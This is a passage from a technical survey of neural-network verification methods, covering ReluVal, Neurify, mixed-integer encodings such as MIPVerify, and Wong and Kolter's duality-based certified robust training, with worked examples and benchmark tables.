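Katz and colleagues put their program and experiments online, so anyone with a new verifier could run it on the same problems. The properties were also realistic, because they describe what a collision-avoidance system should do. For image classifiers, researchers usually have to settle for checking local robustness.

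The benchmark was also about the right difficulty. General-purpose solvers had failed on most of the much simpler questions that Katz and colleagues gave them about these networks. Reluplex could answer nearly all of the harder questions, but slowly enough to leave plenty of room for improvement. Bunel and colleagues at Oxford soon included the networks in their comparison of verifiers.

One feature of the benchmark was unusual: the networks have only five inputs. ReluVal made good use of this.

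### How ReluVal keeps track of shared inputs

ReluVal keeps track of the inputs that neurons share, which interval arithmetic ignores. For each neuron, it stores a lower and an upper bound on the neuron's value, both written as linear formulas in terms of the network's inputs. Wang and colleagues call the pair a symbolic interval.

The ReluVal paper illustrates its method with a network that has inputs x between 4 and 6 and y between 1 and 5. Its two hidden neurons compute 2x + 3y and x + y, and the output is the first minus the second. The goal is to show that the output never exceeds 20. Interval arithmetic puts the hidden neurons in [11, 27] and [5, 11], and so the output in [0, 22], which is too wide to prove this. Both neurons are always positive, so their ReLUs change nothing and ReluVal can subtract their formulas instead of their intervals. The result is x + 2y, which lies between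 6 and 16.

An unstable ReLU is harder to handle because no single linear formula describes its output. ReluVal sets the lower formula to 0. It can keep the upper formula if that formula is positive throughout the region, and otherwise replaces it with the largest value it can take there. The neuron's bounds therefore usually become constants, as in interval arithmetic, and no longer show how its output depends on the inputs.

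In the running example, both ReLUs are unstable, so ReluVal gets the same lower bound on y as interval arithmetic (−8), and the property remains unproved.

### Cutting the input box

When the bounds are too loose, ReluVal cuts the input region in two and tries again on each half. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) accordingly describes it as symbolic reachability analysis, which computes the outputs a network can reach, combined with a search that refines the input intervals. For each box, the program works as follows:

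1. Compute bounds on the output. If they prove the property, the box is finished.
2. Otherwise, run the network on the point in the middle of the box. If the output breaks the property, this point is a counterexample.
3. Otherwise, halve the range of one input and repeat the procedure on both smaller boxes.

In the running example, halving the range of x1 improves the lower bound on y from −8 to −6. If x1 lies in [−2, 0], for instance, a is at most 2 and b is at most 4. Halving x2 as well cuts the square into quarters, and then even plain interval arithmetic is enough:

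| Quarter | Range of a | Range of b | Lower bound on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 and x2 in [0, 2] | [0, 4] | 0 | −4 |
| x1 and x2 in [−2, 0] | 0 | [0, 4] | −4 |
| x1 in [0, 2], x2 in [−2, 0] | [0, 2] | [0, 2] | −4 |
| x1 in [−2, 0], x2 in [0, 2] | [0, 2] | [0, 2] | −4 |

All four bounds are above −5, so the property holds. The bounds in the last two rows are still below the true minimum there, −2, but they are tight enough for the proof. Reluplex settled the same example with a single split, on whether a is active. That split cuts the square along the diagonal x1 + x2 = 0, while ReluVal can only cut parallel to the sides.

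ReluVal chooses which input to halve by estimating how strongly each one affects the output. It computes a range for the gradient, in which an unstable ReLU has a slope between 0 and 1. It then multiplies each input's largest possible gradient by the width of that input's range and halves the input with the highest product. If the gradient shows that the output only rises or only falls as an input grows, ReluVal checks just the two ends of that input's range instead of halving it.

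Wang and colleagues also prove that cutting the input region finely enough makes the bounds as tight as desired. If each input's range is cut into N equal pieces, the computed output range is too wide by at most 2L·w/N, where w is the width of the input region and L is a constant that limits how fast the computed range can grow with w. Their printed formula combines only N boxes, but covering a region with d inputs takes Nᵈ, and this number eventually limits the method.

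### ReluVal and Neurify against Reluplex

The boxes are independent, so different processor cores can work on them in parallel. Some boxes need far more cutting than others, so ReluVal moves work from busy threads to idle ones. Wang and colleagues ran it on a server without using a graphics processor. They report 8 cores in one place and 16 in another for ReluVal, and 8 for Neurify.

The table gives their running times in seconds for the ten original properties.

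| Property | Reluplex | ReluVal | Neurify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 443,561 | 14,603 | 459 |
| 2 | 123,420 | 117,243 | 16,492 |
| 3 | 35,040 | 19,019 | 601 |
| 4 | 13,920 | 442 | 55 |
| 5 | 23,213 | 217 | 21 |
| 6 | 220,331 | 47 | 1.5 |
| 7 | over 86,400 | 9,240 | 564 |
| 8 | 43,200 | 40 | 33 |
| 9 | 116,442 | 15,640 | 921 |
| 10 | 23,683 | 11 | 1.2 |

Most of the Reluplex times are 12 to 24% longer than those Katz and colleagues published. The time for property 8 is exactly twelve hours, which looks more like a time limit than the length of a finished run. For property 2, Wang and colleagues left out two networks on which rounding errors had led Reluplex to report false counterexamples.

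ReluVal was faster than Reluplex on every property, from 5% less time on property 2 to some 4,700 times faster on property 6. The speedup was less than eightfold on properties 2, 3 and 9, so the extra cores could explain all of it if Reluplex ran on only one. They can't explain speedups of a hundred times or more, as on properties 5, 6, 8 and 10. Wang and colleagues report an average speedup of 200 times across these properties and five they added, though the median of the fifteen ratios is 107.

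They also measured what each part of ReluVal contributes. Symbolic intervals cut the running time by 99.99% compared with plain interval arithmetic and halving. Choosing the most influential input cut it by up to 96% compared with halving the inputs in a fixed order. The check for rising or falling outputs cut it by about 17%.

Cutting the region into boxes can also show where a network makes errors. In one test, Wang and colleagues fixed four inputs and let the distance to the intruder vary from 400 to 10,000 feet. ReluVal proved that the network gives the right advice up to 6,402 feet and found errors beyond that distance. It also found counterexamples more reliably than a standard attack that follows the gradient from random starting points. ReluVal found a counterexample for all 40 properties known to be false, compared with 24 for the attack when given 50 starting points.

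### Why halving fails with hundreds of inputs

Halving the range of each of five inputs produces 32 boxes. Doing the same for the 784 pixels of an image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes, or about 10²³⁶.

ReluVal can halve the ranges of only some inputs, but when there are many inputs, halving one range tightens the bounds very little. If a neuron adds up n inputs, each between −1 and 1, its value ranges from −n to n, a width of 2n. Halving the range of one input reduces that width by 1, which is 10% with five inputs but only 0.06% with 784, and the program then has two boxes to check instead of one.

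ReluVal's results on an MNIST network with 1,024 ReLUs fit this explanation. ReluVal proved 956 of 1,000 images robust when each pixel could change by at most 1 (pixel values normally run from 0 to 255), and 721 when the limit was 2. Wang and colleagues later reported that it always timed out on such networks once the limit reached 5.

### What Neurify changed

Neurify keeps a linear formula for an unstable neuron, whereas ReluVal switches to numeric bounds. Neurify also splits on neurons instead of cutting the input box as ReluVal does.

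For a ReLU with input x and pre-activation bounds l < 0 < u, Neurify encloses the output between two parallel lines:

u·x/(u − l) ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ u·(x − l)/(u − l)

The upper line is the upper side of the triangle that Ehlers used in Planet. The lower line has the same slope and passes through the origin. Each line differs from the true output by at most −l·u/(u − l), whereas ReluVal's constant upper bound can be off by up to u. With l = −4 and u = 4, the largest error is 2 for Neurify and 4 for ReluVal.

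In the running example, the upper lines are the same limits that the triangle gave, so Neurify also finds the exact minimum, y = −4, with no splitting. Planet needed a linear programming solver to find it, but here Neurify only has to substitute one formula into another.

Neurify's lower bound is looser than ReluVal's for some inputs. At a_in = −4, Neurify's lower line allows a = −2, while ReluVal's lower bound is 0, which is the ReLU's actual output. Still, Wang and colleagues found that the new formulas removed on average about 60% more of the overestimation than symbolic intervals did. Another group developed a similar relaxation at the same time, in the tool Fast-Lin.

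When the bounds do not settle a property, Neurify splits on the unstable neuron whose input has the most influence on the output. That neuron needs no relaxation in either of the two resulting cases. A linear programming solver then checks whether either case could still contain a counterexample. If neither can, the property holds. If the solver returns a candidate, Neurify runs the real network on it, because the other unstable neurons are still relaxed and the candidate may be false. If the candidate is false, Neurify splits on another neuron.

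This brings back the case splits of Reluplex and Planet, along with a solver, but a split removes all the error at one neuron, however many inputs the network has. On an MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs and a limit of 5 per pixel, the relaxation alone left 58 of 100 images undecided after the time limit, and splitting reduced that to 12.

On ACAS Xu, Neurify was faster than ReluVal on fourteen of the fifteen properties, and its total running time was about a ninth of ReluVal's. Wang and colleagues attribute the speedup to Neurify's tighter relaxation. They also report that Neurify was 5,000 times faster than Reluplex, but they call this figure an average in one place and a maximum in another. It cannot be the maximum, because Neurify was almost 149,000 times faster on property 6.

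The results on larger networks matter more for later work. Neurify checked a network that steers a car from camera images. The network has 30,000 inputs and 10,276 ReLUs, more than thirty times as many ReLUs as an ACAS Xu network. With a one-hour limit for each of 220 properties, Neurify proved 80, found counterexamples to 82 and ran out of time on 58. The proofs covered only small changes to the images. Neurify proved that the steering angle stays within 30 degrees of the original for five of ten images when every pixel could change by up to 1, and for none of them when every pixel could change by up to 5.

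### ACAS Xu in 2025

Researchers still use the ACAS Xu networks to compare verifiers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports results for a version with 186 problems. It tests the first four properties on all 45 networks and each of the other six properties on a single network. Each problem had a time limit of 116 seconds, so the whole set could take at most six hours.

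Of the seven tools, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and nnenum solved all 186 problems, proving the property in 139 and finding a counterexample in 47. PyRAT solved 185 and CORA solved 183. On the first dozen problems in the published results, nnenum typically took less than two seconds per problem, and it ran without a graphics processor. α,β-CROWN took about eight seconds, including about six to start up.

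The benchmark can therefore still identify weak verifiers, but it no longer distinguishes between the best ones. Relusplitter, another benchmark in the same contest, makes old problems harder by rewriting networks to compute the same function with more unstable neurons. ACAS Xu is one of its four sources. α,β-CROWN, the best tool on Relusplitter, solved 78% of the problems.

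## What did mixed-integer programming add?

Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) optimizes a linear objective under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. A ReLU network can be written in this form by giving each unstable neuron an extra variable that equals 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive. Commercial solvers such as Gurobi and CPLEX already search over such variables, so the verifier does not need its own search procedure.

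In the first trials of mixed-integer programming for verification, the solver Gurobi did poorly against Reluplex but slightly better than Planet when given Planet's linear constraints. Five papers from 2017 developed the approach further. One of them introduced MIPVerify, which produced the first exact robustness figure for a handwritten-digit classifier.

### One binary variable per ReLU

Take an unstable ReLU with input x, output y and pre-activation bounds l < 0 < u, and add a variable z that must be 0 or 1. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, describe the ReLU with four linear constraints:

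- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ x
- y ≤ u·z
- y ≤ x − l·(1 − z)

To see that this is correct, check both values of z.

- If z = 0, the third constraint gives y ≤ 0, so y = 0. The second then requires x ≤ 0. The fourth becomes x ≥ l, which is true anyway.
- If z = 1, the fourth constraint gives y ≤ x, so y = x. The first then requires x ≥ 0. The third becomes y ≤ u, which is true anyway.

The two cases are exactly the inactive and active states of the ReLU. They overlap only at x = 0, where both give y = 0.

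A MILP solver begins by letting z take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program. If this does not settle the question, the solver picks one binary variable and solves two linear programs, one with the variable fixed at 0 and the other with it fixed at 1. It then splits each branch in the same way, discarding a branch as soon as its linear program shows that it contains no counterexample.

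The first linear program turns out to be Planet's. The third constraint requires z ≥ y/u, and the fourth requires z ≤ 1 − (y − x)/(−l). A fractional z can satisfy both only if

y/u ≤ 1 − (y − x)/(−l), which rearranges to y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

This is the upper side of the triangle relaxation, and the constraints y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x are its other two sides.

### Why the constants matter

The encoding stays correct if one large number M replaces the bounds, with −M in place of l and M in place of u. Many textbook encodings use this method, known as "big-M". But the relaxation then allows y to rise to (x + M)/2. For a neuron whose input lies between −1 and 9, the true output at x = 0 is 0. The relaxed output there can reach 0.9 with the exact bounds, 4.5 with M = 9, and 5,000 with M = 10,000.

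In the running example, both ReLUs have bounds −4 and 4. With binary variables p and q, the upper limits are:

- a ≤ 4p and a ≤ a_in + 4(1 − p)
- b ≤ 4q and b ≤ b_in + 4(1 − q)

Adding all four inequalities cancels p and q and gives 2a + 2b ≤ a_in + b_in + 8. Since b_in = −a_in, this simplifies to a + b ≤ 4, the same bound that Planet's triangles gave. The property therefore holds, and the solver does not have to branch.

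With M = 10 instead of 4, the same sum gives only y ≥ −10. The solver has to branch on p, and in each half it can still prove only y ≥ −7, so it has to branch on q as well. It solves seven linear programs instead of one. Real solvers would tighten the constants of such a small problem automatically, but tightening them well becomes harder as networks get deeper.

### Four early encodings

The first of the five papers, *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess, May 2017), gave each neuron its own M, computed with interval arithmetic, and left out the binary variable when a neuron was stable. On digit classifiers with 100 or 200 hidden neurons, this was not reliably faster than using a uniform M of 10,000. Solving time fell from 478 seconds to 187 on one problem but rose from 517 to 764 on another.

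Tighter bounds helped much more. Cheng and his co-authors computed them by solving a small MILP for each neuron that covered only the layers just before it, and they also set the solver to branch on early layers first. On the larger network, four problems that had run for an hour without an answer now took 54 to 128 seconds. Some easy problems became slower, and one took 328 seconds instead of 0.3, presumably because computing the bounds took longer than the search they were meant to shorten.

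A month later, Lomuscio and Maganti (2017), in *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, used a single "sufficiently large" M throughout. They contributed a formal statement that the MILP has a solution exactly when some allowed input leads to an output in the specified set. They tested the encoding on a 48-ReLU network that balances a pole on a moving cart. Gurobi proved three specifications and found a counterexample to a fourth, each in less than a second. The counterexample was a state near the left end of the track in which the controller pushes the cart the wrong way.

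*Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks* (Dutta, Jha and colleagues, 2017) introduced Sherlock, a tool that gives the MILP solver less work. Sherlock searches for the largest or smallest output by following the gradient, which takes little compute, and uses a MILP only to check whether any input does better by more than a small tolerance. If one does, the gradient search resumes from there. In the running example, a search from the point (1, 1) would reach (2, 2), where y = −4. With Sherlock's tolerance of 0.001, the MILP would then check whether any input gives y ≤ −4.001. None does, so the minimum lies between −4.001 and −4. Sherlock still relied on a large M, and it failed at about 250 neurons on randomly generated networks with dense connections.

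In December, Fischetti and Jo (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs*, used separate constants for the positive and negative sides of each ReLU. They tightened both by solving two small MILPs per neuron, one layer at a time. If the solver reached its limit of five minutes, they kept the best bound it had proved so far. (Cheng's group had stated that such MILPs give correct bounds only when solved to optimality, but Tjeng and colleagues point out that an unfinished run also yields a valid, looser bound.)

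Each test problem was to find the smallest total change to an image that makes a network classify it as a different, chosen digit. For a network with 54 hidden ReLUs, tightening the bounds raised the share of problems solved within five minutes from 24% to 98%. These times exclude the tightening, which Fischetti and Jo needed to do only once per network because their bounds covered every possible image. Networks with about 100 ReLUs could still take an hour or more per image.

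### How MIPVerify computes its bounds

Tjeng and colleagues at MIT built MIPVerify around better bounds. Like Fischetti and Jo's model, it uses separate values for l and u, called asymmetric bounds in the MIPVerify paper. It also has two features that the four other MILP verifiers lacked.

First, MIPVerify computes bounds only for the inputs being verified. Many neurons that are unstable over all possible images are stable inside the small box around one image. In the running example, if x1 and x2 vary only between 0.9 and 1.1, a_in lies between 1.8 and 2.2 and b_in between −2.2 and −1.8, so both neurons are stable and need no binary variable. But MIPVerify has to compute new bounds for every image.

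The second, progressive bound tightening, keeps that price low. For each neuron, MIPVerify works as follows:

1. Compute an upper bound with interval arithmetic. If it is at most zero, the neuron is always inactive, so stop.
2. Compute a lower bound in the same way. If it is at least zero, the neuron is always active, so stop.
3. If the sign is still open, repeat both steps with linear programs that relax the ReLUs of all earlier layers to triangles.
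4. If the sign remains open, give the neuron a binary variable and use the tightest bounds found.

Stopping once a neuron is known to be stable loses nothing, because a tighter bound would not improve the encoding. Planet, by contrast, solved linear programs for every neuron. MIPVerify also skips linear programs throughout the first layer, where interval arithmetic already gives exact bounds because the pixels vary independently.

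The same bounds can rule out labels. If the highest possible score for "7" is below the lowest possible score for "3", no allowed change can make the network output "7", so the MILP can omit that label.

### What each feature contributed

None of the four earlier verifiers had public code, so Tjeng and colleagues estimated the value of their own improvements by removing them one at a time. They used an MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs and allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. Times are averages per image.

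| Feature removed | Computing bounds (s) | Solving the MILP (s) | Total (s) | Linear programs in the search, mean | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.44 | 0.08 | 3.52 | 1.9 | 0% |
| Progressive tightening | 7.66 | 0.11 | 7.77 | 1.9 | 0% |
| Restricted input region | 1.49 | 56.47 | 57.96 | 650 | 0.5% |
| Asymmetric bounds | 4,465 | 133 | 4,598 | 1,279 | 3% |

The complete program spent 98% of its time computing bounds and hardly any on the search. For more than 95% of the images, the solver did not branch at all, because quick calculations beforehand had already determined the state of nearly every neuron. This almost eliminated the exponential search that makes verification hard in theory.

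Removing progressive tightening doubles the total time but doesn't lengthen the search, because the program still finds equally good bounds, only more slowly. Without the restricted input region, the program can reuse one set of bounds for all images, but the search takes about 700 times as long. The table leaves out the 3,593 seconds it took to compute those bounds. Removing asymmetric bounds has the most surprising effect, because most of the extra time goes into computing bounds. This is probably because loose constants in one layer also loosen the linear programs for the next, so errors accumulate and more neurons need refinement.

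The experiment covers a single network trained to be provably robust, so the exact ratios may not hold for other networks. It is also an indirect comparison with the earlier verifiers, three of which lacked all three features.

### The first exact robustness figures

A classifier's adversarial error is the share of test images that it misclassifies, either as given or after some allowed change. Before MIPVerify, researchers could only bound this number. Attacks gave a lower bound, because they can miss counterexamples, and incomplete verifiers gave an upper bound. For the network in the table, the bounds were 4.11% and 5.82%.

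MIPVerify resolved all 10,000 test images and found that the adversarial error was exactly 4.38%. This took about ten hours on eight processor cores, roughly as long as training such a network on one graphics processor. The attack, a standard method called projected gradient descent, had missed 27 vulnerable images. It missed far more when larger changes were allowed. On a network trained and tested at ε = 0.4, it found an error of 39.22%, while the exact error was 48.98%.

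These results depended partly on Gurobi. With GLPK, the open-source package that had slowed Planet, the average time per image rose from 3.5 to 36 seconds and almost 4% of the images timed out. Tjeng and colleagues also report that MIPVerify was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex at finding minimum adversarial distortions.

The largest network MIPVerify checked was a residual network, a type with shortcut connections between layers. It classifies CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and has 107,496 ReLUs, over 350 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. With each pixel allowed to change by up to 8/255, MIPVerify took 15 seconds per image on average and left only 0.31% of the images undecided. The network misclassifies 73% of unaltered test images, and its adversarial error is between 77.29% and 77.60%. The result shows that an exact verifier can handle a network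 of this size, although this one is too inaccurate for most uses.

### Time follows the unstable neurons

A complete verifier could check a network with 107,496 ReLUs because only about 1,900 were unstable for a typical image. Tjeng and colleagues found that the total number of ReLUs is a poor predictor of verification time. The table shows their averages for five MNIST networks at ε = 0.1.

| Type of network and training | ReLUs | Unstable | Labels ruled out | Seconds |
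|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, provable robustness | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 | 3.5 |
| Small convolutional, trained on attacks | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 | 136 |
| Large convolutional, provable robustness | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 | 46 |
| Two hidden layers, trained on attacks | 400 | 55 | 4.8 | 3.7 |
| One hidden layer, provable robustness (another method) | 500 | 298 | 0 | 312 |

The first two networks have the same shape and differ only in their weights. The second has 4.5 times as many unstable neurons and takes 39 times as long to verify. The slowest network has just 500 ReLUs, but more than half of them are unstable and the bounds don't rule out any labels.

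The number of unstable neurons does not fully explain verification time. The large convolutional network has slightly more unstable neurons than the slowest network but takes about a seventh of the time, perhaps because so many labels are ruled out early. Networks trained in different ways also differ in other respects, so comparing them cannot isolate the cause.

In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) ran a more direct test by training networks to have fewer unstable neurons. They added a penalty of −tanh(1 + u·l) for each neuron, where l and u are its lower and upper bounds. The penalty is close to −1 if the bounds have the same sign, and close to 1 if they have opposite signs and are far from zero. Training therefore pushes both bounds to the same side of zero.

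For MNIST at ε = 0.1, the penalty cut MIPVerify's average verification time from 6.43 to 0.49 seconds and raised the share of images it proved robust within two minutes from 91.6% to 94.3%. Across all the networks tested, verification became 4 to 13 times faster. This is good evidence that unstable neurons cause much of the delay, but the gain comes from changing the network, so it does not help with verifying an existing one.

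The same paper shows that the number of nonzero weights also matters. For a network trained on attacks, MIPVerify could prove only 19% of images robust, even with an hour per image. After Xiao and colleagues added a penalty on large weights during training and set the smallest weights to zero, MIPVerify proved 89% robust with two minutes per image. Test accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points.

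### Stronger formulations

The triangle depends only on the range of the value entering a ReLU. That value is a weighted sum, and each term has its own range. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (Anderson, Huchette and colleagues, 2018) uses those ranges to shrink the region further.

Their example is y = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.5), where x1 and x2 lie between 0 and 1. The value entering the ReLU ranges from −1.5 to 0.5. At the point (1, 0) it is −0.5, so the true output is 0, but the triangle allows y to be as high as 0.25. Now consider two constraints that hold whether the neuron is active or inactive:

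- y ≤ 0.5z
- y ≤ x2 − 0.5z

The first is already part of the usual encoding, and the second is new. Adding them gives y ≤ 0.5·x2, which forces y to be 0 at (1, 0) even when z is fractional.

Anderson and colleagues prove that one such constraint for every subset of a neuron's inputs, together with the usual lower limits, gives the tightest relaxation of that neuron. A neuron with 100 inputs would need 2¹⁰⁰ constraints, far too many to write down. But finding the constraint that the current solution violates most takes time proportional to the number of inputs, so the program can start with the usual encoding and add constraints as needed.

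They tested this on two MNIST networks with 692 ReLUs each, using Gurobi with a limit of 30 minutes per problem. On a network with ordinary training, the average time fell from 1,233 to 174 seconds, and the usual encoding failed to finish 79 of the 100 problems. On a network trained with a penalty on large weights, the average fell from 435 to 9 seconds. Simple bounds showed that 73% of the ReLUs in the second network were stable, compared with 28% in the first.

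## How did linear programming duality bring verification into machine learning?

The verifiers described so far check networks that are already trained. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2018; first released in November 2017) brought verification into training, so that the finished network would come with a guarantee of robustness.

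Training adjusts a network's weights in many small steps, each meant to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are. Training for robustness replaces the loss on each image with the worst loss that any allowed change to the image can cause. An exact verifier could help compute this worst loss, but Wong and Kolter judged such tools "too computationally costly to be integrated easily to a robust training procedure". Later results from MIPVerify support that judgment, since it needed 3.5 seconds per image on a network that Wong and Kolter's method had made easy to verify. At that speed, 100 passes through the 60,000 MNIST training images would take about eight months.

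Attacks take much less computation, but they only give a lower bound on the worst loss. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, point out that minimizing a lower bound can mislead training, because the loss looks smallest where the attack misses the most. A loose upper bound overstates the loss, so training that minimizes an upper bound tends to avoid the places where it is loose. Wong and Kolter therefore needed an upper bound on the loss that they could compute quickly enough to use at every training step.

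### A bound without solving the linear program

They started from a linear program like the one Planet solves before it begins to split, with a triangle replacing each unstable ReLU. The program minimizes the true label's lead over one other label, over all inputs within ε of the original. If the minimum is positive for every other label, the network is robust around that image. But the program has a variable for every neuron, and an MNIST image needs nine such programs, one for each wrong label, so solving them all during training would still take too long.

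Duality gives a lower bound on the minimum without solving the program. The idea is to multiply the constraints by suitable numbers and add them so that the unknowns cancel. In the running example, adding the upper limits from the two triangles did this and gave y ≥ −4, with multipliers of 1 for each limit and ½ for each of the equations that define a_in and b_in. A worse combination gives a looser bound, but the bound still holds. For example, limiting a and b to 4 separately gives y ≥ −8, which is too loose to be useful here.

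The multipliers are the variables of a second linear program, called the dual. Multipliers that meet the dual's constraints are called feasible. They always give a valid lower bound on the original program's minimum, and the best ones give that minimum exactly. A verifier that can quickly find reasonably good multipliers therefore does not need a solver.

### The dual network

Wong and Kolter showed that one pass through the network, from the output back to the inputs, produces feasible multipliers. The pass closely resembles backpropagation, the procedure that training already uses to compute gradients. With the signs arranged to match the running example, it works as follows:

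1. Write the quantity to be bounded as a weighted sum of the network's outputs. The weights in this sum are the first coefficients.
2. To go back through a linear layer, multiply the coefficients by the transposed weight matrix. Add each bias, times its neuron's coefficient, to a running constant.
3. At a ReLU, set the coefficient to zero if the neuron is inactive and keep it if the neuron is active. If the neuron is unstable, multiply the coefficient by u/(u − l). If an unstable neuron's coefficient g was negative, also add −g·u·l/(u − l) to the constant. This amount is always negative.
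4. At the inputs, where the coefficients are v_j and the original image is x, the lower bound is the constant plus Σ v_j·x_j − ε·Σ |v_j|.

The third step follows from the triangle. A neuron with a negative coefficient lowers the sum most when its output is as large as possible, so the bound uses the triangle's upper side, which has slope u/(u − l). For a neuron with a positive coefficient, the bound uses a lower limit on the output. Any line αx with α between 0 and 1 lies on or below the ReLU, and the dual allows any α in that range. Wong and Kolter fix α in advance at u/(u − l), the same slope as the upper side.

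In the running example, the original point is (0, 0) and ε is 2.

| Stage | Coefficients | Constant |
|---|---|---|
| Output, y = −a − b | −1 for a, −1 for b | 0 |
| After the ReLUs, where u/(u − l) = ½ | −½ for a_in, −½ for b_in | −2 − 2 = −4 |
| Inputs | −½ + ½ = 0 for both x1 and x2 | −4 |

The bound is −4 + 0 − 2·0 = −4, the exact minimum, and it proves the property.

The fixed slope did not loosen the bound here because both coefficients were negative. With a positive coefficient, it can, because the lower line is then the same as Neurify's and falls below zero for negative inputs. Choosing α = 0 would avoid this. Wong and Kolter accepted the looser bound because a fixed slope turns the backward pass into plain matrix multiplication, which can handle many neurons at once. Fast-Lin computes the same bounds in a different way.

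### Finding the pre-activation bounds

The same method computes the lower and upper bounds, l and u, that the pass requires for every ReLU. Interval arithmetic gives exact bounds for the first hidden layer. For each neuron in the second layer, Wong and Kolter treat the value entering it as the network's output and bound it from both sides, using the first layer's bounds. They repeat this for each later layer, using the bounds already computed.

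If y in the running example were a hidden neuron, the pass above would give its lower bound of −4. The upper bound comes from minimizing −y = a + b. The coefficients of a and b are now positive, so the constant stays at zero, and the input coefficients cancel again, which gives y ≤ 0. The range [−4, 0] is exact, while interval arithmetic gave [−8, 0].

The difference grows with depth. Wong and Kolter tested a random network with four hidden layers of 100 neurons, in which one output could vary only from 1.81 to 1.85. Their bounds were close to that range, but simple layer-by-layer bounds ran from −11.68 to 13.47. They concluded that such layer-by-layer bounds were of little use for robust classification, but later work on interval-based training overturned that conclusion. Their own bounds also loosened considerably on random networks as ε increased.

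Computing all the bounds takes one pass for every input coordinate and one for every unstable neuron. Wong and Kolter said this part of the method scales worst.

### What training on the bound achieved

To train a network, Wong and Kolter compute a lower bound on the true label's lead over each of the other labels. They then calculate the usual loss using these bounds in place of the actual leads. The result is at least as large as the worst loss that any allowed change to the input can cause. Every step of the computation, including the pre-activation bounds, has a gradient, so ordinary training methods can reduce this loss. Some runs failed to converge at ε = 0.1, which Wong and Kolter fixed by starting ε at 0.05 and raising it gradually over the first half of training.

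They compared ordinary and robust training on four data sets: MNIST, pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), photographed house numbers (SVHN) and recordings of human activity (HAR). "Error under attack" is the error rate against projected gradient descent attacks, and "provable error" is the share of test examples without a proof of robustness.

| Data | ε | Training | Ordinary error | Error under attack | Provable error |
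|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | ordinary | 1.07% | 81.68% | 100% |
| MNIST | 0.1 | robust | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | ordinary | 9.36% | 81.85% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | robust | 21.73% | 31.63% | 34.53% |
| HAR | 0.05 | ordinary | 4.95% | 63.82% | 81.56% |
| HAR | 0.05 | robust | 7.80% | 21.52% | 21.90% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | ordinary | 16.01% | 83.43% | 100% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | robust | 20.38% | 33.74% | 40.67% |

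On MNIST, no attack within ε = 0.1 can push the error above 5.82%. The training method raises the error on unperturbed images by 0.73 percentage points on MNIST and more than doubles it on Fashion-MNIST. Training the MNIST network took about five hours on one graphics processor, 100 to 1,000 times as long as ordinary training.

For three of the four ordinary networks, the bound certifies no images. Attacks succeed on most of those images, so no method could have certified many of them. But the bound is also tighter on the robust networks, because few of their neurons are unstable and the triangle relaxation adds no error at a stable neuron. Wong and Kolter found that many of the robust MNIST network's convolutional filters had become all zeros.

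Even on these networks, the bound loosens as ε grows. Tjeng and colleagues computed exact errors for networks of the same design, each trained for a different ε. The bound exceeded the exact error by 1.4 percentage points at ε = 0.1, by 6.8 at 0.2 and by 13.5 at 0.4.

### Scaling to CIFAR-10

The computation needed for the bounds grew with the square of the number of hidden neurons, which ruled out much larger networks. *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (Wong, Metzen and colleagues, 2018) reduced this to linear growth by estimating the terms that took a lot of computation, such as the sum Σ |v_j| in the last step of the pass. Computing that sum exactly for every neuron in a layer requires one pass per input coordinate.

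The estimate relies on a property of the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped distribution with very heavy tails. If each v_j is multiplied by an independent random number from this distribution and the products are added up, the absolute value of the total has a median of exactly Σ |v_j|. This sum can therefore be estimated by sending a few dozen random vectors through the network and taking the median absolute value of the results. The estimate is only needed to guide training, and the exact bound, which a proof requires, can be computed afterwards. With ten random vectors, a pass through the MNIST training set took less than a minute.

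Wong and colleagues also extended the method to shortcut connections and to activations other than the ReLU by deriving a dual rule for each type of layer. The largest network they trained has the same design as the CIFAR-10 residual network that MIPVerify checked.

They also tried cascades, in which each network trains only on the images that earlier ones could not certify. At test time, an image passes through the networks in order until one certifies its own answer. The table shows the results for the residual networks on CIFAR-10.

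| Allowed change per pixel | Model | Provable error | Ordinary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | single network | 46.11% | 31.72% |
| 2/255 | cascade | 36.41% | 35.93% |
| 8/255 | single network | 78.22% | 71.33% |
| 8/255 | cascade | 70.95% | 70.77% |

This was a large improvement on the previous best provable error for changes of 2/255, which was 80%. The cascades achieve it partly by giving up ordinary accuracy. The same happens on MNIST, where the best cascade had a provable error and an ordinary error of 3.13%, while a single large network had a provable error of 3.67% and an ordinary error of 1.08%. The CIFAR-10 networks trained for changes of 8/255 are wrong on about 70% of unaltered images, compared with 90% for random guessing.

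### A dual for any activation function

The earlier figure of 80% came from a group at DeepMind. In *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) used duality to check existing networks. Their method keeps every activation function exact but replaces the equations that connect the layers with penalty terms, each weighted by a multiplier. Each neuron then becomes a separate problem with one unknown, which a formula can solve. Any set of multipliers gives a valid bound, and a simple gradient method improves them step by step.

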